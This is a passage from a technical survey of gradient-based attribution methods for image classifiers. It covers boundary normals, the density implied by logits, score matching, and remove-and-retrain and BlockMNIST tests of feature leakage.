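The second method averages the gradients of all the linear regions on the path between the boundary and the input, weighting each by how much of the path lies in its region. It also replaces the black image often used as the baseline. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) explains that the usual baseline is arbitrary, but that a baseline with a different label makes attribution a search for the features that changed the decision.

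Applied to the log-odds, both methods correct the ranking in the two worked examples:

| | Ellipse at (0.5, 0.1) | ReLU network at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.71 | 1 |
| Gradient at the input | (−1.0, −0.8) | (−1, 0) |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | (−1.23, −3.16) | (−1, −4) |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | (0.13, 0.58) | (0.11, 0.89) |

The entries in the last row add up to the log-odds, because the log-odds are zero at the boundary.

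Most of the computation goes into searching for the nearest boundary point. Finding the exact point is NP-hard for these networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Wang and colleagues instead ran three standard attacks, algorithms that look for small changes to an input that alter its label, and kept the closest result. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the first attack took up to 100 steps at each of seven distances, and the other two took up to 100 steps per run. The search can therefore approach a thousand gradient computations per image. The integration adds only about 20, and a plain gradient map needs one in total.

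The search found a different label for only 72.1 per cent of the images on the ordinary ImageNet network. For the rest, the method started from the last point of the first attack, which had not crossed the boundary. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network the success rate was 98.7 per cent, but the average distance to the point found was 0.412 with the first attack alone and 0.120 with the second added. That distance is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, and a weak search can return the normal to the wrong piece of the boundary.

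Wang and colleagues judged the maps using the boxes ImageNet annotators had drawn around the objects. One measure was the share of positive attribution that fell inside the box, and another was how far the attribution inside the box was positive rather than negative.

| Method | Share inside box, ordinary | Share inside box, robust | Positive part within box, ordinary | Positive part within box, robust |
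|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Boundary-based Saliency Map | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Boundary-based Integrated Gradients | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The map taken at the boundary did no better than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that one piece of the boundary is not enough. Another possibility is that the advantage of Boundary-based Integrated Gradients comes largely from multiplying by $x-x'$. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the nearest boundary point satisfies $x-x'=F(x)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$, so feature $i$ receives

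$$\frac{F(x)\,w_i^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

This is never negative when $F(x)$ is positive, so every feature with a nonzero weight gets positive credit, whether or not it lies on the object. One would expect this effect alone to produce the jump from about 0.50 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the reference point contributes to it. The share of attribution inside the box is better evidence, and by that measure SmoothGrad matches the boundary method on the ordinary network without any search.

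In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) concluded that robust training makes methods that need little computation, such as Integrated Gradients, give effectively the same explanations as the boundary method. The box scores do not support this, because the boundary method's lead over Integrated Gradients grew from 0.04 on the ordinary network to 0.09 on the robust one. They also acknowledge that many boxes miss relevant objects or are too large. More fundamentally, a network may base its decision on the background, in which case a correct map would score badly.

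### Measurements and theory from 2026

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the shape of the boundary, which they defined using the log-odds. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the label, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on. They also measured how sharply the boundary curves near 50 of the images.

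Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter and moved them further from the images. The training method mattered much more than architecture or accuracy. A flat boundary has almost the same normal over a wide area, so this result supports the claim that robust models have smoother boundaries. However, the gradient at the image may not match that normal, because the gradient can change direction between the image and the boundary.

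Paiton and colleagues also found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, so the nearest normal is only one of many almost equally short ways to flip a decision. An auditor who examines a single normal could miss dozens of others that involve different pixels.

*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the boundary normal is a scaled copy of the input. The paper calls data sparse when a model can change its loss on one training example without affecting the others, and calls a classifier normal-aligned when, at every training example, the gradient of each logit is a multiple of that example. Normal alignment is related to alignment with the nearest boundary normal, but is a different property.

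Near a training example $x$, a piecewise-linear network has log-odds $w^{\top}x+b$. If the same linear function continued to the boundary, the distance from $x$ to the boundary would be $(w^{\top}x+b)/\lVert w\rVert$. For a given length of $w$ and a given $b$, this distance is largest when $w$ points in the direction of $x$. Walker and colleagues prove that, for sparse data and with a limit on the size of the gradients and offsets, the classifier with the lowest training loss is normal-aligned. This classifier is also as robust as possible at the training examples, when robustness is measured with this linear function.

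If a tumour classifier were fully normal-aligned, its log-odds gradient at a training slide would be exactly normal to the local linear boundary and would also look like the slide. The smallest change that flips the decision would be to fade or brighten the whole image. The map would show the boundary correctly, but an auditor would learn nothing from it about nuclei in particular.

Alignment is only partial in actual models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Walker and colleagues measured an average alignment of 0.31 for a kernel-based model on tabular data and 0.38 for a variant that encourages alignment. Attacks flipped 68.3 per cent of the variant's correct predictions, compared with 71.6 per cent for the original model, but the variant was also less accurate, at 83.2 per cent compared with 84.9. In networks trained on handwritten digits, alignment decreased as they added more altered copies of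 the training images, a common practice with image classifiers.

An auditor can measure a boundary normal without access to gradients. *Normal Alignment* (2026), which uses "normal alignment" in another sense, reconstructs networks from their predicted labels. The method starts at a boundary point, changes feature $\ell$ by $\alpha$, and then changes feature 1 by $\beta$ until the input is back on the boundary. Since the normal $n$ is perpendicular to the combined move, $n_\ell/n_1=-\beta/\alpha$. Repeating this for every feature gives the normal except for its length and sign. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values and would need as many searches, so the method suits small inputs better.

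### What a boundary normal tells an auditor

A normal at the nearest boundary point gives the auditor the smallest change that flips the decision, for a chosen measure of distance. It also identifies the rival class on the other side. If the angle between this normal and the log-odds gradient at the slide is small, the ordinary log-odds map is a good guide to the nearby boundary. In the ReLU example the angle is 76 degrees, so the map is a poor guide.

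The auditor cannot judge from the normal whether the change is realistic. On the ordinary ImageNet network, the average distance of 0.548, spread evenly over all the pixel values, would change each by about a third of a grey level out of 255. Paiton and colleagues likewise found that the first 50 changes to an image were hard to see for an ordinary network, while for a robust one they became noticeable at around the twentieth. If an invisible change is enough for the network to classify a tumour slide as healthy, the auditor has learned that the prediction is fragile, but not that the network would change its answer if the nuclei were smaller.

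A normal can also include features that never vary in practice. Suppose a border pixel is black, with value zero, on every training slide. The network's first-layer weights on that pixel have no effect on any training prediction, so reducing the loss does not require changing them, and they can still appear in the normal. Walker and colleagues make a related point about networks without offsets: the part of a gradient perpendicular to a training input does not affect the output there, so fitting that example does not require removing it. To judge whether an altered slide could occur, the auditor needs to know how slides are distributed, which the decision boundary does not show.

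## The class density implied by the logits and the experiment that tested it

A classifier's logits can also model how its inputs are distributed. Srinivas and Fleuret used this idea to explain why logit gradients tend to highlight the object in ordinary networks, even though training doesn't constrain how those gradients look. They hypothesized that a trained network's logits imply a density for each class, and that the gradients look orderly because this density resembles the real one.

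### How the logits define a density

Suppose that the exponential of each logit is proportional to the joint density of the input and the class:

$$p_\theta(x,y=i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j\int e^{f_j(x)}\,dx$$

The subscript $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and marks densities that belong to the network rather than to the data. The constant $Z$ makes the total probability one. Summing over the classes gives a density of inputs, $p_\theta(x)=\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}/Z$, and Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a class:

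$$p_\theta(y=i\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(x,y=i)}{p_\theta(x)}=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

This is the softmax formula, so the density reading agrees with every prediction the classifier makes. To get the class-conditional density, divide the joint density by $p_\theta(y=i)$, the implied frequency of the class:

$$\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)=f_i(x)-\log Z-\log p_\theta(y=i)$$

Only the first term on the right depends on the input, and therefore

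$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x\mid y=i)=\nabla_x f_i(x)$$

The logit gradient is the score of the implied class density, which Srinivas and Fleuret call the implicit density model. The score does not depend on the constant $Z$, an integral over all possible images that nobody can compute. Srinivas and Fleuret assumed that all classes are equally common, but the result holds without that assumption.

Srinivas and Fleuret credit this connection to John Bridle's 1990 work on the probabilistic interpretation of network outputs, which the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) also cites when it derives softmax from an energy function. Energy is the negative logarithm of an unnormalised density, so probable inputs have low energy. Grathwohl and colleagues applied the idea to modern image classifiers, defining the energy of an input as $-A(x)$, where $A=\log\sum_j e^{f_j}$. Two networks with identical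 predictions can differ in $A$. The part of the logits that has no effect on classification is therefore, up to a constant, the network's entire model of $\log p(x)$.

### What holds by definition and what depends on training

The logit gradient equals the score of the implied density for any network with a finite $Z$, including an untrained one with random weights. Whether that density resembles the distribution of the data is an empirical question.

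In the two-feature tissue example, network A's implied densities match those of the data exactly. Network B, with logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$, implies no density, because the integral of $e^{x_1}$ over all nucleus sizes is infinite and no constant can normalise it. Pixel values are bounded, so $Z$ is finite for an image classifier, but the implied density can still be wrong. If nucleus size is limited to any bounded range, network B implies that tumour slides with nuclei two units above the tumour average are 7.4 times as common as average ones, when in the data the reverse is true.

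Cross-entropy training cannot distinguish A from B. For networks with many classes, the small size of the usual shift allows a more specific conclusion. Each logit is $f_j=\log p_j+A$. If the mean logit hardly varies with the input, as seems to be the case for ordinary ImageNet classifiers, averaging over the $C$ classes gives

$$A(x)\approx-\frac1C\sum_{j}\log p_j(x)+\text{constant}$$

The implied density of an input then depends only on the network's predictions. It is highest where the network assigns most classes a probability near zero, so it measures a kind of confidence. In network B, whose mean logit is exactly zero, $A$ is lowest at $x_1=0$, on the decision boundary, where real slides are most common. If the logit gradients of such a network resemble the real class scores, the resemblance must come from the decision rule, because the network has no separate information about how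 common an input is.

### Training the density as well as the classifier

Grathwohl and colleagues made the implied density match the data by training for it. Their joint energy-based model is an ordinary classifier whose training maximises $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log p_\theta(x)$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed. The second depends on $Z$, but its derivative with respect to the weights can do without it:

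$$\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial A(x)}{\partial\theta}-\mathbb E_{x'\sim p_\theta}\!\left[\frac{\partial A(x')}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

Each update raises $A$ at a real image and lowers it at images drawn from the network's own density. Grathwohl and colleagues drew these images by Langevin sampling, which repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient of $A$ and adds a little random noise.

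On CIFAR-10, the joint model was 92.9 per cent accurate, compared with 95.8 per cent for a comparable classifier. Most of that gap came from removing batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations, which alone lowered accuracy to 93.6 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the joint model was 72.2 per cent accurate and a classifier with the same architecture 74.2 per cent. Maximising $\log p_\theta(x\mid y)$ instead of the sum above reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 30.1 per cent, so training a model of each class does not by itself produce a good classifier.

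The sampling is slow and can make training unstable. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the original method takes about 20 sampling steps per update, and later versions either keep these steps or train a second network to generate the samples. Almost all work on these models has used images.

There is a simpler way to remove the freedom in the logits. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) adds one more class to the training data, made of uniform random noise. Every input has the same density $u$ under this noise. If $\pi_i$ and $\pi_{\text{noise}}$ are the class frequencies, the ideal classifier satisfies

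$$f_i(x)-f_{\text{noise}}(x)=\log p_{\text{data}}(x\mid y=i)+\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{noise}}\,u}$$

The last term is constant, so the gradient of this difference is the real score of the class, and a shift common to all logits cancels. This works for an ideal classifier, but with large photographs, telling an image from random noise is so easy that a network may learn little about which images are more typical. *DiffRatio* (2025) points out that a classifier's estimates of log density ratios can converge to the correct values without their gradients converging. The small, fast ripple that can spoil a loss gradient is one way this can happen.

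### Activation maximisation and pixel perturbation

The density reading also changes the meaning of activation maximisation, which starts from a random or blank image and alters it step by step to raise one logit. Simonyan and colleagues used this method to generate typical images of a class. Each step follows the logit gradient, which is the score of the implied density, so the procedure climbs towards a peak of $p_\theta(x\mid y)$. It becomes Langevin sampling if suitable random noise is added at each step. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the resulting images may be of limited use for understanding how the network tells classes apart.

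In network A, the procedure ends at $(1,0)$, the average tumour slide, but in network B the nuclei keep growing without limit. Practitioners often prevent this with an image prior, an extra term that favours realistic images. Subtracting such a term, $\tfrac12(x_1^2+x_2^2)$, from network B's tumour logit gives it a peak at $(1,0)$, as in A. An auditor who saw this typical slide might conclude that the network had learned what tumours look like, when much of that information came from the added term.

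Pixel perturbation is a test of attribution maps. It deletes the pixels that a map ranks as least relevant, usually by replacing them with a fixed or random value, and records how much the output changes. A small change counts in the map's favour. If the output is a logit and $v$ is the change to the image, then

$$f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x+v\mid y=i)}{p_\theta(x\mid y=i)}$$

The test therefore measures whether the altered image is about as probable as the original under the implied density. For the slide $(0.5,2)$ in network A, replacing the stain strength with its average of zero raises the tumour logit by 2, and replacing nucleus size with zero lowers it by only 0.375. By this measure, staining is the more relevant feature, although replacing it leaves the probability of tumour at 0.73, while replacing nucleus size lowers it to 0.5.

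Srinivas and Fleuret recommend scoring the test on probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. They used accuracy in their own experiment, which avoids a circular argument. They wanted to find out whether the implied density affects the maps, and a test scored on logits would have measured that density itself.

### Score matching

To test their hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to bring the implied density closer to the data, or push it further away. They used score matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. It compares the gradients of two log densities instead of the densities themselves:

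$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{p_{\text{data}}}\,\tfrac12\big\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta(x)-\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

Nobody knows the real score, $\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}$. But expanding the square leaves only one term that contains both gradients, and integration by parts removes the unknown from it:

$$-\int p_{\text{data}}\,\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta\,dx=-\int\nabla p_{\text{data}}\cdot\nabla\log p_\theta\,dx=\int p_{\text{data}}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla^2\log p_\theta\big)\,dx$$

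The last step assumes that the data density fades to zero at the edges. The objective becomes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb E_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla^2\log p_\theta(x)\big)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla\log p_\theta(x)\rVert^2\right]+\text{constant}$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2\log p_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density, and its trace adds up the curvature along each feature. Minimising the trace makes the log density curve downwards around real inputs, and minimising the gradient term pushes its slope there towards zero, as at a peak.

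Applied to network B, score matching supplies what cross-entropy leaves out. Subtract $\tfrac{u}{2}(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ from both logits, which changes no prediction whatever the value of $u$. For tumour slides, the average trace is $-2u$ and the average gradient term is $\tfrac12-u+\tfrac32u^2$, so the objective is

$$\tfrac12-3u+\tfrac32u^2$$

This is smallest at $u=1$, which gives network A's logits up to a constant. Healthy slides give the same answer by symmetry.

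For a real image classifier, the trace is the expensive part. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, each with its own second derivative. A standard shortcut, Hutchinson's estimator, averages $v^{\top}\nabla^2 f_i\,v$ over random vectors $v$, but takes two backward passes per vector. Srinivas and Fleuret found a cheaper version. To second order, adding small noise $v$ changes the logit by

$$f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\approx\nabla f_i^{\top}v+\tfrac12v^{\top}\nabla^2f_i\,v$$

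The linear term averages to zero, since $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel value, the trace is therefore approximately

$$h(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E_{v\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\big]$$

Estimating $h$ from one noise vector takes one extra forward pass and no backward pass. Increasing the noise scale $\sigma$ makes the estimate vary less between draws but makes the approximation worse.

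Score matching was also unstable. With a finite number of training images, a network can lower the objective without limit by placing an ever narrower peak on each image. Adding noise to the inputs, the usual remedy, did not help in this case, so they penalised large values of $h$ as well. The full loss for an image of class $i$ was

$$\ell_i(x)+\lambda\Big(h(x)+\tfrac12\lVert\nabla f_i(x)\rVert^2+\mu\,h(x)^2\Big)$$

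with $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and $\mu=10^{-4}$.

### The 2021 experiment

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-100. They replaced its ReLUs with softplus, a smooth approximation, because ReLU networks have no curvature within each linear region. They trained one version normally and another with score matching. For the third they used anti-score-matching, which rewards a larger trace up to a limit of 1,000 and should push the implied density away from the data. For the fourth they used a gradient-norm penalty, which only discourages large input gradients.

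They then started from random inputs, used gradient ascent to raise a class's logit, and gave the resulting images to a separately trained classifier. The share of images that this classifier assigned to the intended class is the GAN-test score, which researchers devised for generative adversarial networks (GANs).

| Training | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
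| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |

None of the images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm models were smoother. Srinivas and Fleuret also checked the implied density by adding random noise to real images and plotting $e^{f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)}$, the density of the noisy image relative to the original. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones. Score matching and the gradient-norm penalty reduced this problem, while anti-score-matching made it worse.

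To test the attribution maps, they deleted the pixels that the logit gradient ranked least relevant, replaced them with the image's mean pixel value, and measured accuracy. When each network used its own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-norm models kept the most accuracy and the anti-score-matched model kept the least. But a network that is robust to altered images would do well in this test even with a poor map. So they also tested the ordinary network alone, using each of the four networks' gradients in turn to choose which pixels to delete. The ranking was the same, and the score-matched and gradient-norm maps did better than the ordinary network's own. Both tests showed similar trends on CIFAR-10.

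Srinivas and Fleuret concluded that better alignment between the implied density and the data makes gradients more structured and more explanatory. They conjectured that ordinary training unintentionally produces some of this alignment.

### Other explanations for the results

The gradient-norm result is awkward for this conclusion, because a penalty not aimed at density produced the best samples of the four. Srinivas and Fleuret took this to mean that such models learn the density implicitly, and left the reason open. A short calculation points the other way. If the predicted probabilities are correct, the average squared length of the correct class's logit gradient at an input is

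$$\sum_ip_i\,\lVert\nabla\log p_i+\nabla A\rVert^2=\sum_ip_i\,\lVert\nabla\log p_i\rVert^2+\lVert\nabla A\rVert^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $\sum_ip_i\nabla\log p_i=\sum_i\nabla p_i=0$. For given predictions, a penalty on this gradient is therefore lowest when $A$ is constant, which means that the logits imply the same density for every input. The gradient-norm penalty thus pushes $A$ towards carrying no information about $p(x)$, though a real network may not reach that point. Score matching would instead push $A$ towards the real $\log p(x)$.

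The two density checks can't be used to distinguish a good density model from a smooth classifier, because a network with constant $A$ could still do well on both. Its logits would be log-probabilities, so gradient ascent would produce images with strong evidence for one class, which is what the GAN-test measures. Adding noise to a real image usually makes the correct class less probable, so noisy images would also get a lower implied density than real ones.

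The noise check also measures something close to what the training optimised. Apart from a constant factor, $h(x)$ is the average change in the logit when noise is added. Score matching penalises networks in which noise raises the logit, and anti-score-matching rewards them, so where the resulting networks fall in the noise plot shows little more than that the training worked.

Smoothness could also explain the attribution results. Every training modification that improved the maps also made the logits less sensitive to small changes in the input, and the one that worsened the maps encouraged strong curvature. With smoother gradients, whole patches of background tend to rank as irrelevant, and filling such a patch with an average colour may do less harm than altering the same number of pixels scattered over the image. The experiment included no model that was smooth but poorly aligned, or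 well aligned but rough, so it cannot separate the two causes.

The test that uses other networks' gradients to explain the ordinary network has a different problem. If another network's map scores higher than the network's own gradient, the score probably depends on locating the object, a task that is much the same for every network trained on these images. An auditor wants to know what is particular to one network, such as a reliance on staining.

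The GAN-test scores were also erratic. Srinivas and Fleuret tried 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ for score matching, and the scores ranged from 0.97 to 85.64 per cent. Seven of the 20 were below the ordinary network's 59.47. With $\lambda$ at the main experiment's value, raising $\mu$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ reduced the score from 73.39 to 40.72 but barely changed accuracy. One of the highest scores, 82.81, came from the smallest $\lambda$, a thousandth of the main value. Differences of 10 or 20 points between single networks are therefore weak evidence, though the drop to 16.40 under anti-score-matching is stronger evidence.

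The hypothesis was meant to explain why ordinary networks have orderly gradients, but in this experiment the density implied by the ordinary network's logits was higher for noisy images than for real ones. The implied density was therefore wrong at least in the directions in which random noise changes an image. It might still be right in other directions, such as from one realistic image to another, but the experiment didn't measure that.

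### Later tests

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, made the comparison that the 2021 experiment lacked. They obtained the score from diffusion models, generative networks that learn to remove noise from images. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is such a network's estimate of the clean image behind a noisy one, the score of the noisy images is

$$\nabla\log p(x,\sigma)=\frac{D(x,\sigma)-x}{\sigma^2}$$

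They compared this with the logit gradients of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a measure of visual similarity based on the activations of another network. The gradients of ordinary classifiers were not very similar to the score. Similarity rose as training made the classifiers more robust, and then fell when robustness became excessive. This is direct evidence against close alignment in ordinary networks, and it favours an explanation based on robustness. (The paper also revised the theory, replacing the distribution of whole images with that of their class-relevant parts.)

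The measure compares how two pictures look, so it can miss differences in sign or scale that matter for a score. For the main CIFAR-10 results, Srinivas and colleagues summed the logit gradients of all classes and compared the sum with the score of all images pooled. That sum is only a multiple of the mean logit's gradient, whereas the gradient of the implied $\log p_\theta(x)$ is an average weighted by the predicted probabilities, $\sum_jp_j\nabla f_j$. However, they found the same pattern when they used the predicted class and a class-conditional diffusion model, so the main finding does not depend on this choice.

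Smoothness and density alignment changed together in 2021, but not in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper measured the energy $-f_y(x)$ of CIFAR-10 images before and after an adversarial attack. The average difference was 10.18 for an ordinary network, a factor of about 26,000 in implied density, compared with 5.93 for a joint energy-based model and 1.46 for a network with standard adversarial training. But the energies of real images and images generated from the network overlapped much more in the joint model than in the adversarially trained networks. A network can therefore be very smooth around real images and still be a poor model of their density.

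Srinivas and Fleuret had suggested that ordinary training might align the two densities because stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, may act like a mild gradient-norm penalty. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) provide some support for the smoothing half of this idea. They prove, under idealised assumptions, that a larger learning rate leads to networks whose outputs curve less with respect to the input, and in their experiments the gradient maps were harder to manipulate. Methods that penalise curvature directly took about four times as long to train. But Mehrpanah and colleagues differentiated log-probabilities, from which $A$ has already cancelled, so their results do not test whether a network learns the density of its inputs through ordinary training. If the effect does resemble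 a gradient-norm penalty on the logits, the calculation above suggests that it would flatten $A$ rather than align it.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) ran the most controlled test of whether density training improves attribution maps, in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 joint energy-based models with the same architecture and data, varying only the weight $\alpha$ on the density term, from 0 for a pure classifier to 1 for a pure density model. They then compared the ImageNet models' attribution maps with maps of the regions people had clicked on as informative for recognising the object.

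Agreement was highest at $\alpha=0.3$. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at 0, and they became less focused again above 0.3. Some density training thus made the maps more like human ones, as the 2021 hypothesis predicts, but putting more weight on the density term reduced agreement. The decline at $\alpha=1$ is partly trivial, since that model never learns to classify, so the decline at intermediate values is more informative. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people attend to the features that best separate categories, which a network learns from $p(y\mid x)$, though they describe this as an interpretation after the fact.

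Their models also processed compressed codes from a separate image encoder rather than raw pixels, and density training may smooth a network as well as align it. Agreement with human clicks is also a limited measure. If a tumour classifier relied on staining, a map centred on the nuclei would agree well with a pathologist but misrepresent what the classifier used.

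## Gradients that mark where class evidence appears in other images

Researchers can test an attribution map without a human reference by deleting the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how much harder the images become to classify. Using a version of this test, Shah and colleagues found that in some ordinary networks, pixels with large gradients carry less information about the class than pixels with small ones. They explain this by feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where class evidence appears in other images.

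### Removing pixels and retraining

Deleting pixels from a test image produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. If accuracy then falls, the deleted pixels may have been informative, or the network may have failed because the picture was unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the second effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. But new networks they trained on pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53 per cent.

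Their test, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains new networks on the altered images:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a chosen share of the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

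A larger fall in accuracy suggests a better map. Hooker and colleagues applied the test to 18 ways of ranking pixels on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. Squaring the gradients of noisy copies of an image before averaging them worked far better. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, did worse than a single map.

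Shah and colleagues wanted to know whether features with larger gradients matter more than features with smaller ones, which requires a comparison of both ends of the ranking. Their version, DiffROAR, keeps only the top-ranked $k$ per cent of pixels, sets the rest to zero and retrains. It then does the same with the bottom-ranked $k$ per cent and subtracts the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%)$$

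A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

### Negative scores for some ordinary networks

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit and averaged five runs for each setting. They used fully connected networks with two hidden layers on two datasets and ResNets on the other two.

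| Data | Network | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Fully connected | Positive for every $k$ below 100 | Positive and clearly higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | Close to random for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40 | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad groups) | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40 | Positive |

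On SVHN, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary one. Allowing larger perturbations during robust training raised the scores further on all four datasets.

The results for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 were similar with loss gradients, which gave ordinary networks negative scores below about 30 per cent. Logit shifts therefore cannot explain the results. Changing the learning rate and other training settings made little difference, and so did filling the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros.

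The advantage of robust networks holds more generally than the negative scores of ordinary ones. When 20 per cent of the pixels were kept, three other architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after robust training. Without retraining, ordinary fully connected networks had positive scores, as robust ones did, but the ResNets still showed the original contrast.

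### Information in the data and use by the network

A retrained network can use any information left in the images, even information the original network didn't use. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that remove-and-retrain therefore indicates the key features in a dataset more than it measures a particular model.

Suppose a hospital's network classifies tissue slides by staining alone, so a correct attribution map would rank staining above nucleus size. If a network retrained on only staining reached 90 per cent accuracy and one retrained on only nucleus size reached 95, the correct map would get a DiffROAR score of −5. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR assumes the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features, but this evidence is about complete images.

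The shape of the deleted area also affects retrained accuracy. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each image in a standard dataset of bird photographs without using any map. Accuracy after retraining was 71 per cent when they deleted scattered pixels and 28 per cent when they deleted a single rectangle of the same size. Using a blurry map to choose pixels deletes connected areas, so the map can score well for reasons unrelated to the network.

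To test this, Song and colleagues blurred existing attribution maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's maps made its CIFAR-10 result match those of two methods that had done slightly better.

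The same bias could affect DiffROAR. A rough map scatters its top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels across the picture, so either set may preserve a coarse image of the object. A smooth map can put the object in one set and the background in the other, which would raise the score. Robust networks tend to have smoother maps, which may explain part of their advantage.

Mask shape might even produce negative scores. In a rough map, the smallest absolute gradients lie wherever the gradient changes sign, which can happen all over the object. If the largest gradients cluster more tightly, the bottom-ranked pixels could preserve more of the object's outline. We cannot tell from the photographs alone whether this happened, because nobody knows exactly which pixels the networks used.

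### BlockMNIST

Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where they knew which region of each image was informative. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and this digit determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines that is unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

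Ordinary and robust networks both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the logit gradients of the ordinary networks were large in both blocks, while those of the robust networks were large only on the digit.

In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit was always on top. Ordinary networks trained on it had large gradients on the digit and small ones on the null block. The null block was as uninformative as before, but no digit ever appeared in its place. This result is the main evidence that leakage depends on where class evidence appears in other images.

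Networks trained with the digit on top were only about 55 per cent accurate when it was at the bottom, so they had learned to look for digits in a particular place, even though a convolutional network applies the same pattern detectors everywhere. The main results also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together. Shah and colleagues also tested whether the gradients were left over from the random initial weights. The gradients before and after training were uncorrelated, and those after training were at least ten times as large.

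Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation also marked the null block in ordinary networks, and layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes marked only that block. Occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records the change in the output, marked the null block too. On BlockMNIST-Top, this leakage disappeared for all these methods except layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet.

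### A theorem and a ten-number example

Shah and colleagues proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each input has $d$ blocks, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One block from the first half, chosen at random, contains $y\,u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed unit vector. Every block contains noise of length at most $\eta$, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise.

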